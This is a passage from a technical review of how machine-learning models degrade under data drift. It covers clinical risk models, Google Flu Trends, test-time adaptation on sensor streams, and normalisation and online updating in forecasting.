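$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

When the outcome rate falls from 7.7% to 6.2%, each patient's odds fall to 0.79 times their former value, so a 20% risk becomes 16.5%. The ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUROC does not reveal the change.

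Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, report that the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 while the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. All seven models increasingly overestimated the risk.

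The regression models' overestimates grew over the years, while those of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network stayed small and stable. Davis and colleagues found a strong link between the growing overestimates and the falling injury rate. They connected the differences between models to concept drift, a change in how the predictors relate to the outcome.

Van Calster and colleagues describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated risk across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%. The AUROC remained between 0.79 and 0.85.

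The model predicted more deaths because patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. But surgery and aftercare had improved, which lowered the actual death rate and may have made surgeons more willing to accept risky patients. Unlabelled data from the later years would have been misleading, because the inputs suggested more deaths. A few hundred recent outcomes would have revealed the error.

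### Models pretrained on health records

In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the records of up to 1.8 million Stanford patients to predict which medical codes would appear on a patient's next day. They then froze the network and used its summary of each patient as the input to a logistic regression, a simple model with few parameters. They compared this with a logistic regression on thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether a given drug appeared in the past week.

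Both regressions were trained on patients admitted in 2009–2012. The pretrained network lost less AUROC than the simpler approach on two outcomes. For stays of at least a week, its average loss was 1.3%, compared with 4.5% for the simpler approach. For transfer to intensive care in 2017–2021, the losses were 3.3% and 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, however, the pretrained network lost 7.3% and the simpler approach 4.4%. Calibration was better in some cases and worse in others.

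Larger pretraining sets gave better results, but they also included later years. The largest ran to 2019 and the smallest stopped in 2012, so part of the gain may come from more recent data. The study does not compare pretraining with regular retraining, and all the data came from one hospital.

### Retraining and robust training

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly favour retraining and show more clearly how often it is needed. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, replayed five years of emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. When a child arrived, the model estimated the child's chance of admission. The sum of a day's probabilities is the expected number of beds needed. The bed error is the average gap between this number and actual admissions, which averaged about 38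 a day.

| Retraining | AUROC | Bed error per day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining every three years gave as good an AUROC as retraining every week, but more than twice the bed error. The error of the model that was never retrained grew from 2.73 beds in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, mostly because the model predicted too few admissions. The share of children admitted rose from 19.7% to 20.9%, which accounts for about 2 beds a day, so correcting for the overall admission rate would have removed only a small part of the error.

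In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern at a second Perth hospital. They trained on data from 2016 and 2017 and tested on the following six years. Without retraining, the average AUROC was 0.875, higher than the 0.860 in the training period, yet the bed error averaged 7.4. Retraining every three or six months reduced the bed error to between 4.0 and 4.5, with no significant difference between the two schedules. Performance was worst in early 2022, during the region's first major wave of COVID-19. Each retraining used all earlier data, so the most recent patterns had little weight.

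Both hospitals learn the outcome within hours or days. Weekly retraining would be less useful for a model that predicts 30-day readmission, because its newest outcomes are always a month old.

More recent training data do not always give better predictions. The Hong Kong study *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested all of them on 2018. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 with data from 2008, 0.881 with 2013 and 0.878 with 2017, so using ten-year-old data lowered it by less than 0.03. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, flexible refitting could make predictions worse when there were too few recent cases to support the extra parameters. This is the same trade-off between random error and drift that determines the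 best training window.

There is less evidence on robust training. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) sets out a way to test it using simulations of 15 periods, in which the effects of 100 predictors drift gradually and also shift suddenly, as they might after a change of coding system. It scores each method on the current period and, separately, on all later ones. The best method can differ between the two scores, so the choice depends on how long the model must run before its next update.

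*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) tests alignment with patients from 2012 to 2021 as the source and later patients as the target. DANN improved only minimally on a model without adaptation. The paper's own adaptation method achieved relative F1 gains of 16% for predicting diagnoses and 14% for predicting heart failure, so adaptation to a later period can help. However, these are the new method's first tests, and the study does not evaluate it under further change.

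Hospitals can also use unlabelled data to decide when to retrain a model. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* covers 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals and describes a monitoring system that looked for shifts without needing outcomes. Updating the model when the system found a shift significantly improved performance during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a monitor would miss a change like the one in the home-battery example, where the inputs stay the same.

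### How models age across many datasets

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, used 32 datasets covering delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, patient delays at four clinics, and temperature and humidity in Basel. They ran 20,000 trials for each dataset and each of four standard kinds of model. In each trial, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model a random number of days later. The score was the model's squared error at that age divided by its squared error just after training.

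Model quality declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of dataset and model. Some models got worse gradually, some were accurate for a year and then failed abruptly, and some kept the same typical error while their worst errors grew. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after about a year while a linear regression stayed accurate. The errors of a network trained on three months of weather had a strong yearly cycle, with higher peaks than those of the same network trained on a full year.

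The 91% is a rough figure. Squared error grows with the scale of a series, so if a share price doubles and the percentage error stays the same, the squared error quadruples. The datasets also overlap, since 26 of the 32 cover airports or shares in one country, which are exposed to the same weather systems, holidays and markets. But Vela and colleagues left out series with abrupt changes and models that were poor to begin with, so the sample doesn't include the most obvious failures.

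They conclude that ageing is separate from drift and is caused by the models. The comparison between models supports a weaker claim, that the choice of model determines how much damage a given drift does. If the distribution of inputs and outcomes stays the same, so does a frozen model's expected error. Ageing therefore requires some drift, even if a plot of the series does not show it.

### Changes in records and care

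When a model's accuracy falls, the records seldom show why. In October 2015, US hospitals switched their diagnosis codes from ICD-9 to ICD-10. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports that performance had been declining slightly and then fell significantly after the switch. Because the switch changed how diagnoses were recorded rather than the patients themselves, a table that translates old codes into new ones is a more direct remedy than alignment.

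The switch fell within one of the three-year groups in the Boston data, so it may have contributed to the losses that Guo and colleagues measured there. Because they could date records only by these groups, they could not determine how fast the models degraded.

Place and time can also change together. Epic, a hospital software company, developed a widely used sepsis model on data from 2013–2015. Guo and colleagues cite its results at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018–2019, where it performed worse than expected and raised many false alarms. Without results from the original hospitals in the later years, we cannot tell how much of the loss came from drift and how much from the change of hospitals.

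### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. It was meant to match the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which come out about two weeks late. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's, as *The Parable of Google Flu* recounts.

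Google chose the search terms for the first version of Google Flu Trends from 50 million candidates to fit only 1,152 data points, so some of them probably matched by chance or because they were popular in winter. That version missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which began outside the usual season, and Google updated it that year. The new version overestimated flu levels in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

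Changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause of its flu forecast's errors than alarming news coverage. The coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu in the 2012–13 season, but the errors lasted two years. Google began to suggest additional searches in 2011, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely followed the errors. On this explanation, the same number of flu cases now came with more flu searches, so Google caused the concept drift in its own forecast. The evidence is only that the dates and patterns match, because outsiders could not rerun the original system.

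From 2009 to 2013, a simple model based on past CDC figures and the season estimated flu levels more accurately than Google Flu Trends, which used current searches. Its average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Combining the two and correcting for Google's recent errors reduced the error to 0.232. The search data was useful, but only when combined with the CDC figures, which arrived late.

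### When using a model changes its data

A model that influences decisions can make its own predictions look wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that when doctors successfully treat patients whom a model marks as high-risk, some of the predicted events never happen. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk without treatment, and doctors treat everyone above 15%. If treatment halves the risk, 10 patients have the event instead of 20, so in the records the model appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two.

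A model retrained on these records would predict a 10% risk for such patients, which is below the threshold. Doctors who followed it would stop treating them, and the number of events would rise back to 20. Avoiding this requires giving the retrained model data on who received treatment and estimating what would have happened without it, for example through a trial that withholds the predictions from some doctors.

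## Experiments with models that keep adapting on unlabelled streams

A model that recognises activities on a watch may never receive labels for what the wearer was doing. Test-time adaptation updates such a model after training, using only its inputs and its own predictions. Researchers developed the standard methods on shuffled images, and several break down when the examples arrive in their natural order or when the stream is long.

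### Tent: adapting towards confident predictions

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced the method on which many later ones build. It uses the normalisation layers that many networks contain. For each feature $x$, such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

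Without adaptation, a network in use keeps the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ of its training data. Tent discards them and handles each batch of new examples in three steps:

1. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the batch and makes its predictions.
2. It measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. A 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33.
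3. It takes one gradient step that lowers the average entropy by changing $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the network's weights. The new values apply from the next batch.

Lower entropy is a reasonable goal because the network's more confident predictions on corrupted images were more often right. On CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small photographs with severe artificial noise, blur or similar damage, the error was 40.8% without adaptation, 17.3% with batch statistics alone (step 1) and 14.3% with Tent, so most of the gain came from step 1. On ImageNet-C, a larger benchmark of the same type with 1,000 classes, Tent's error was 44.0%, against 49.9% for batch statistics alone and 47.4% for the best robust training method in the comparison.

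The design of these tests suited the method. Wang and colleagues shuffled the images, so a typical batch held many different classes, and its mean and standard deviation mostly reflected the corruption. They also reset the network to its original weights for each type and severity of corruption. Even so, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a network trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers. Most of the network's predictions were already wrong, so making them more confident did not help.

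### A batch of 64 windows from one activity

Suppose one feature of an activity recogniser measures how strongly the wrist moves. In the training data, resting windows average 2 and walking windows average 8. The two activities are equally common and each has a standard deviation of 1, so the overall mean is 5 and the overall standard deviation is 3.2. After normalisation, rest averages about −0.95 and walking about 0.95, and the network separates them at 0. A new wearer's watch then adds 2 to every reading, so rest averages 4 and walking 10.

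| Batch | Statistics used | Mean and standard deviation | Rest after normalisation | Walking after normalisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rest, half walking | Training | 5 and 3.2 | −0.32 | 1.58 | 16% of resting windows misclassified |
| Half rest, half walking | Batch | 7 and 3.2 | −0.95 | 0.95 | Almost no errors |
| 64 windows of walking | Batch | 10 and 1 | – | 0 | Half of the windows misclassified |

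Batch statistics correct the sensor's offset when the batch mixes activities. When every window comes from walking, the batch mean is the mean for walking, and subtracting it removes the information the network needs. A batch of 64 resting windows would look the same as a walking batch after normalisation. With two-second windows that start one second apart, a batch covers just over a minute, so a short walk can fill it.

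Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, measured the effect by presenting the same corrupted images in shuffled order and grouped by class. They also tested on new wearers in two datasets recorded in daily life, HARTH (activities) and ExtraSensory (behaviour recorded by smartphones). The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | CIFAR-10-C, grouped | HARTH | ExtraSensory |
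|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 62.6 | 50.2 |
| Batch statistics | 21.6 | 73.4 | 68.6 | 56.0 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 64.1 | 56.0 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 51.0 | 45.4 |

Tent halved the error with the images in one order and nearly doubled it with the same images in another. On the sensor recordings the increase in error was smaller, but both older methods still did worse than the model without adaptation.

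NOTE changes both steps that depend on the batch. Its normalisation layer keeps the training statistics and corrects them for an example only if that example's own statistics differ from them by more than chance would explain. NOTE updates $\gamma$ and $\beta$ using a memory of 64 past examples, chosen to cover different times and different predicted classes. On the grouped images, the new normalisation layer alone reduced the error from 42.3% to 24.6%. So most of the gain came from correcting each example by its own statistics, and the rest from learning during the stream.

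### How a model's own errors accumulate

Lowering entropy also creates a feedback loop. Suppose a network with two classes gives each example a score $s$ and predicts class A if $s$ is positive. With $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ as the probability of A, a gradient step to lower the entropy changes the score in proportion to $s\,p(1-p)$. This change always has the same sign as $s$, so each example makes the network more confident in the class it already predicts.

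Because all examples share $\beta$, the majority determines which way all the scores move. Suppose 40 examples in a batch have a score of 1 and 24 have a score of −1, all correctly classified, and that $\beta$ adds to every score. With a step size of 1, the first update raises all scores by 0.05 and the second by a little more. If similar batches keep coming, after 12 updates all 64 examples are classified as A, including the 24 that belong to class B. Entropy falls throughout, so the network's objective does not reveal the errors.

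In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested whether this happens in practice over long periods. They built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet images in which one corruption gradually gives way to another, as when fog turns to rain, with nine streams at each of three difficulty levels. They compared the results with those from an older test of 750,000 images that switches abruptly between corruptions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CoTTA learns from an averaged copy of itself and resets a random 0.1% of its weights to their original values at every step. ETA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain and repetitive examples, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. RDumb is ETA with a full reset to the original weights every 1,000 steps.

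| Method | Older test | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues count a model as collapsed when it becomes less accurate than the same network without adaptation. Tent, CoTTA and ETA all collapsed on the long streams, although CoTTA and ETA had looked safe on the older test. Using batch statistics alone did not cause collapse, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next. EATA did not collapse with this network but did with a Transformer, where its accuracy on the medium streams was 38.5%, against 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

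Resetting works because adaptation is fast and decay is slow: ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps on each corruption, then fell more slowly than it had risen. The exact interval matters little. On a set of held-out corruptions, accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 steps, 46.7% with one every 1,000, and 46.4% with one every 2,000. Resetting does not always help, though. On the hard streams, one Transformer scored 8.0% with RDumb and 9.3% without adaptation.

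The streams also suit resetting better than a drifting series would. Press and colleagues adjusted the corruptions to keep the unadapted network's accuracy constant, so the original weights were as good a starting point at the end as at the beginning. If electricity demand or a patient population moves steadily away from the training data, each reset restores a model that fits current data worse than it did at the previous reset. Updating that model requires retraining with outcomes.

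### When the class proportions change

Some methods guard against collapse by assuming that every class is about equally common. SHOT, which adapts the feature extractor and keeps the classifier fixed, adds the term $\sum_k \hat p_k \log \hat p_k$ to its loss, where $\hat p_k$ is the average predicted probability of class $k$. This term is lowest when the predictions are spread evenly across the classes. For a wearer who sits 90% of the time and walks 10%, the correct predictions give −0.33, while an even split gives −0.69. Minimising the term therefore pushes the network to label some of the sitting as walking.

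*Dynamic Adaptation on Non-Stationary Visual Domains* (Shkodrani, Hofmann and Gavves, 2018) tested an alignment method that links labelled source images to similar target images and is designed to use every target image equally often. Between two collections of small photographs, the method reached 61.3% accuracy when the class proportions of the source and target batches were close, and 53.4% when they were far apart. Accuracy without adaptation was 52.7%, so the mismatch removed nearly all of the gain. Weighting the images by the true class proportions restored accuracy to 61.4%, while estimating the proportions by grouping similar images raised it only to 56.2%.

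In a time series, the remedies for collapse and for changing class proportions can conflict. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes a method that tracks how strongly the predictions concentrate on a few classes. It resets some of the network's layers when this concentration rises above its running value, rather than on a fixed schedule, and the size of the rise determines which layers are reset. But a sleeping person's watch should predict sleep for hours, and a rule of this kind could mistake those correct predictions for collapse. The unlabelled inputs alone do not show whether the model has collapsed or the person is still asleep.

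### Choosing the settings

Every method above has a learning rate, a number of update steps and often a threshold. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods under common conditions and found that these settings are very hard to choose. Each update changes the model that processes the next batch, so the best learning rate for one batch depends on all the earlier updates. The benefit of adapting also depended strongly on the quality of the original network. Even with the best settings, none of the ten methods handled all the common kinds of shift, which included changes in class proportions, misleading correlations and streams of related examples.

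Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested ways to select settings without relying on labels for the test data. Only one adaptation method was robust to how its settings were chosen, and it returns to its original weights after every step, so it does not build on earlier adaptation. The only selection strategies that worked consistently used some supervision, either a few labelled test examples or the original training data. A watch could collect labelled examples by occasionally asking the wearer what they are doing.

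### Long streams in 2026

In many methods for adapting to unlabelled streams, one copy of the network, the teacher, supplies labels from which another copy, the student, learns. The teacher is a moving average of past students. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that this works on streams of the usual length, but on longer ones the student's errors gradually enter the teacher and the model can collapse. Keeping the teacher fixed often prevented this and made the methods less sensitive to their settings, but in some cases it slowed adaptation. Like resetting, a fixed teacher ties the model to its original weights, and therefore to the period in which it was trained.

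There is also evidence that collapse is not inevitable. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested Tent, EATA and batch statistics on 256 batches of CIFAR-10-C without a reset. Two of the six corruptions appeared again after 160 batches of the others. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.4% the first time to 76.4% the second, and the other two methods stayed within 0.1 points of their first result.

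Stream length probably explains why this result differs from those of RDumb, whose long streams contain about 117,000 batches. For a watch that makes a prediction every ten seconds and updates every 64 windows, 256 batches last less than two days and 117,000 last more than two years. Good results in the first two days are weak evidence that the watch will still work after a year.

### Sensor streams in their natural order

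Tests on sensor data have given mixed results. In *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026) applied Tent, SHOT and T3A to four large networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity. The tasks included detecting seizures and staging sleep, and the test data came from new patients, datasets or devices. Gains were inconsistent, and Tent and SHOT, which update weights by gradient steps, often made the networks worse, sometimes much worse.

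T3A, which makes no gradient updates, was steadier. For each class, it averages the features of confident predictions, then compares new examples with these averages. It was the only method with a positive average gain on all three of familiar datasets, unfamiliar datasets and recordings from inside the ear. In its best case, seizure detection with one of the networks, it raised balanced accuracy by 18.9 points.

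This advantage does not carry over to every kind of sensor. Wang, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Beyond Clean Data*, filled half of each batch with unsuitable data, such as random noise, environmental sounds or distorted copies of the real signals, and scored the methods on the clean half. On machine faults, T3A's average F1 score was 61.1, against 80.8 for training on the network's own predicted labels. ACCUP, a method designed for time series, scored 80.3. Replacing the part of ACCUP that relies on predicted labels with a loss that draws similar, confidently classified windows together raised its score to 93.0. On activity data, the same change raised the score only from 83.9 to 84.8. The main comparison does not include a network without adaptation, so it does not show whether adapting was better than leaving the network unchanged.

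*Temporal Structure Matters for Efficient Test-Time Adaptation in Wearable Human Activity Recognition* (Zhou, Xie and Jie, 2026) provides the most relevant test for time series, because its recordings from daily life were kept in their original order. Models were trained on one person and tested on another, with six such pairs from HARTH and six from CAPTURE-24, a set of wrist recordings. The table gives average F1 scores.

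| Method | HARTH | CAPTURE-24 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 66.9 | 41.4 |
| Tent | 68.5 | 41.3 |
| NOTE | 55.7 | 37.8 |
| ACCUP | 23.7 | 18.4 |
| OATTA | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| SIGHT | 76.7 | 48.8 |

ACCUP did far worse than the unadapted network. *Augmented Contrastive Clustering with Uncertainty-Aware Prototyping for Time Series Test Time Adaptation* (2025) had introduced it and tested it on activity, machine-fault and sleep data. Zhou and colleagues say that conventional tests shuffle the windows, which may be why the weakness did not show.

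NOTE, which was designed for streams like these, also performed worse than the unadapted network, although it had reduced the error on HARTH in its original test. In that test, Gong and colleagues trained on 15 people instead of one and built NOTE's special normalisation layer into the network before training. Zhou and colleagues started every method from the same pretrained networks, which may have put NOTE at a disadvantage.

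The two methods that clearly beat the unadapted network treat the order of the windows as information. OATTA learns which activities tend to follow which. SIGHT, the method of Zhou and colleagues, starts from the fact that people usually continue what they are doing. For each window, it combines the network's probabilities $p_t$ with an expectation $\pi_t$:

$$\pi_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,q_{t-1} + \lambda_t\,\rho_t, \qquad q_t \propto p_t\,\pi_t$$

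$q_{t-1}$ is the final prediction for the previous window, and $\rho_t$ is an estimate of which activity may be starting. The weight $\lambda_t$ lies between 0 and 1, and grows as the window's features depart from what the previous activity would produce. Suppose the last prediction was 90% walking and 10% standing, $\rho_t$ is 50–50, and the network now gives walking 40%. If the features have hardly changed and $\lambda_t = 0.1$, the final probability of walking is 80%, so SIGHT treats the network's lower probability as noise and keeps predicting walking. If they have changed sharply and $\lambda_t = 0.8$, the final probability is 48% and the prediction switches to standing.

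SIGHT also uses its own predictions to update a reference point for each activity, and pulls that point 1% of the way back to its original position at every window. Without these updates, SIGHT kept about four fifths of its gain on HARTH and two thirds on CAPTURE-24. So most of the improvement comes from using the order of the windows to correct individual predictions, rather than from changing what the model has learned about the activities. Correcting predictions this way leaves less to go wrong over time, but it does not help much if the meaning of the signals changes, for example when a wearer's walk slowly changes after an injury.

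None of these sensor tests isolates that kind of change. They follow new people over time, so the main gap is between one person and another. *WiTTA-Bench*, which compares 20 methods on activity sensing with WiFi signals, likewise tests only shifts to a new environment, person or device. A test of drift would train on a person's early recordings and adapt through later ones, with occasional labels to measure whether the updates still help. Forecasting needs no extra labelling for this check, because the true values arrive once the forecast period is over.

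## Forecasting experiments: normalisation and updating as outcomes arrive

In forecasting, true values become available without manual labelling, but only after a delay. If a model predicts the next 96 hours of electricity demand, the first true value arrives after one hour and the last after four days. Most methods for handling drift either rescale every input, so that a change in level matters less, or keep updating the model as true values arrive.

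### Rescaling each window

*Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift* (Kim et al., 2022) introduced RevIN, the most common form of instance normalisation. For each input window $x$ of $L$ past values, RevIN computes the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$.

The network $f$ receives the rescaled window, and its output goes back to the original scale:

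$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma_x f(\tilde{x}) + \mu_x$$

Suppose the evening peak in electricity demand was 10, 11 and 12 gigawatts in three successive years. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1, so the network receives −1, 0 and 1. If it has learned to continue a straight line, it outputs 2, which becomes $2 \times 1 + 11 = 13$ gigawatts. Worst-case training on single forecasts gave 11 for the same series. A window of 20, 24 and 28 also becomes −1, 0 and 1, so the same output becomes $2 \times 4 + 24 = 32$ gigawatts. The network can therefore use the pattern at levels that never occurred in training.

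Restoring the level at the end distinguishes RevIN from simply subtracting each domain's mean, which can match inputs that have opposite outcomes.

Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, measured how much this helps. They trained the same Transformer with different kinds of scaling and tested it on later dates and on users or sensors not in the training data. Standard scaling uses a single mean and standard deviation for the whole training set. The table gives mean squared errors. The loss with instance normalisation was computed on the rescaled values.

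| Dataset | Past steps used | Steps forecast | Standard scaling | Instance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 168 | 24 | 23.55 | 0.59 |
| Electricity use | 504 | 504 | 23.04 | 0.87 |
| Solar power | 168 | 24 | 2.35 | 1.30 |
| Solar power | 504 | 504 | 3.59 | 2.06 |
| Road traffic | 168 | 24 | 6.51 | 7.27 |
| Road traffic | 504 | 504 | 6.99 | 8.26 |

Normalisation cut the error on electricity use by a factor of 26 to 40. Much of this improvement probably comes from domain generalisation across users rather than protection against drift, since two customers can differ in scale far more than one customer changes in a year. On road traffic, where periods and sensors already resembled one another, normalisation raised the error by 12% to 18%. Berthelier and colleagues found that it moved the training and test distributions further apart.

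They also tested RevIN's parts separately. The original method's learned scale and shift, shared by all windows, made no difference. Computing the training loss before restoring the original scale lowered the error on electricity use at 24 steps from 0.93 to 0.59, possibly because users with large values no longer dominate the loss.

### What normalisation leaves in place

Normalisation cannot help when the same rescaled window starts to be followed by different values. If evening demand used to rise to 13 gigawatts after 10, 11 and 12 but now levels off at 12, the network still receives −1, 0 and 1 and still forecasts 13. Berthelier and colleagues call this conditional shift, which corresponds to concept drift. One of their examples is a single electricity customer whose similar past windows are followed by clearly different futures.

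Rescaling can even make inputs ambiguous. Suppose a substation can deliver at most 30 megawatts. After 10, 12 and 14 megawatts, a forecast of 16 is reasonable. After 20, 24 and 28, a forecast of 32 would exceed the limit, but the network receives the same rescaled inputs both times, so it cannot learn the limit.

RevIN uses the past window's mean and standard deviation for the future, whereas two later methods estimate separate statistics for the future. Dish-TS learns to compute one level and scale for the input and another for the output, both from the input. SAN cuts the window into slices, normalises each slice, and predicts the mean and standard deviation of future slices from those of past ones. Berthelier and colleagues point out that both methods need more complicated training. Both still predict the future level from past data, so they rely on the level continuing to change as it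 did before.

Another way to handle changes of pattern, taken from domain generalisation, is to use only relations that held in every training period. In forecasting, this can discard nearly everything. Suppose that, after rescaling to a variance of 1, the next value averages $a$ times the current one, with $a = 0.9$ in one training period and $a = 0.5$ in another. For a forecast of $c$ times the current value, the gradient in IRM's penalty is $2c(c-a)$. This is zero when $c = a$ or $c = 0$, so only $c = 0$ makes it zero in both periods. With a heavy penalty, the invariant forecaster therefore ignores the current value and always predicts the average.

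ERM on equal amounts of data from both periods gives $c = 0.7$. If $a$ stays at 0.5, ERM's avoidable squared error is $(0.7-0.5)^2 = 0.04$ and the invariant forecaster's is 0.25. If $a$ changes to −0.5, ERM's error rises to 1.44 and the invariant forecaster's stays at 0.25. Invariance reduces error when a relation reverses and increases it when the relation only weakens. In the WOODS test on electricity demand, the methods that can be applied to forecasting scored close to ERM.

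### A leak in early online tests

Updating the model doesn't require the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay constant, but several early tests of online forecasting gave models information that would not have been available in practice. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting*, the 2022 paper that introduced a fast-adapting forecaster called FSNet, treats an input window and its whole forecast window as one sample. When a test releases such samples one after another, the model may be updated on values that would not yet have been observed.

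At step $t$, a model forecasts steps $t+1$ to $t+96$. One step later, only the value for $t+1$ exists. If the experiment updates the model on the whole target at that point, it uses 95 future values. The next forecast covers $t+2$ to $t+97$, so the model has already been trained on 95 of the 96 values it must predict. A model that memorised its last target and shifted it by one step would get all 95 right without having learned to forecast.

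Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, identified the leak and added that only one step of each forecast in this setting lies in the future. Without the leak, the newest forecast with a complete set of outcomes is always 96 steps old. According to *Unmix Drift* (2026), their method, DSOF, updates the model through a slow stream that replays past examples with complete outcomes and a fast stream that uses temporal-difference learning. Temporal-difference learning moves an earlier prediction towards a later one without waiting for all the true values.

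In *Act Now*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested online learning with the leak removed. Existing methods gave too much weight to the present, their errors sometimes rose sharply, and they could perform worse than a model that was never updated. So at least part of the benefit reported earlier came from the test procedure.

Their own method fills in the missing outcomes. If Monday's forecast covers Thursday and only Tuesday's true value has arrived, the model uses Tuesday's newer forecast as a stand-in for Thursday's outcome. This assumes that newer forecasts are better than older ones. If both forecasts miss the same change, the model learns nothing about it from the stand-in, much as gradual self-training can pass on outdated labels. Alongside these quick updates, a slower process trains on complete outcomes from earlier periods.

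On large datasets, Liang and colleagues report average improvements of 28.4% and 19.5% over existing methods. These figures also reflect a new forecasting model and continued updates during the validation period, which close the gap between training and testing, so they do not isolate the effect of the online updates.

PROCEED, another method that *Unmix Drift* describes, tries to compensate for the delay before outcomes arrive. It adjusts the forecaster's parameters based on the difference between the current input window and the latest one whose outcomes are complete. This can work when a change shows in the inputs. Forecasting inputs are past outcomes, so a change often shows in them eventually, but only after the new pattern enters the window.

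In a more recent comparison, online learning gave mixed results when evaluated honestly. *DBCM* (Jeon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared DynaME, an online method that updates the forecaster itself, with iTransformer, a frozen Transformer. DynaME lowered the average error by 2% over 24 combinations of dataset and horizon. It lowered the error by 13% on one dataset at 96 steps but raised it in nine of the 24 combinations.

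### Small adapters around a frozen forecaster

Test-time adaptation for forecasting usually leaves the trained forecaster unchanged and updates small modules around it. One module corrects the input window before the forecaster processes it, and another corrects the forecast. Unlike Tent, these methods learn from true values and do not need to rely on the model's own confidence. They differ in the form of the correction and in the outcomes they use:

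| Method | Correction | Outcomes used for updates |
|---|---|---|
| TAFAS | A full matrix over time steps for each series | Complete past outcomes and the first values of current forecasts |
| PETSA | Smaller, low-rank matrices and a loss on frequencies | As TAFAS |
| DynaTTA | Adaptation speed depends on the estimated shift | As TAFAS |
| COSA | Output only, using a summary of earlier outcomes | All outcomes of the batch it has just forecast |

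TAFAS sets its batch size from the main cycle in the data. For readings every 15 minutes with a daily cycle of 96 steps, it collects 97 consecutive windows. By the time the last window arrives, 96 true values can be compared with the forecast from the first window. If the horizon is 192 steps, TAFAS trains its modules on these 96 values and then revises the remaining 96 steps of that forecast.

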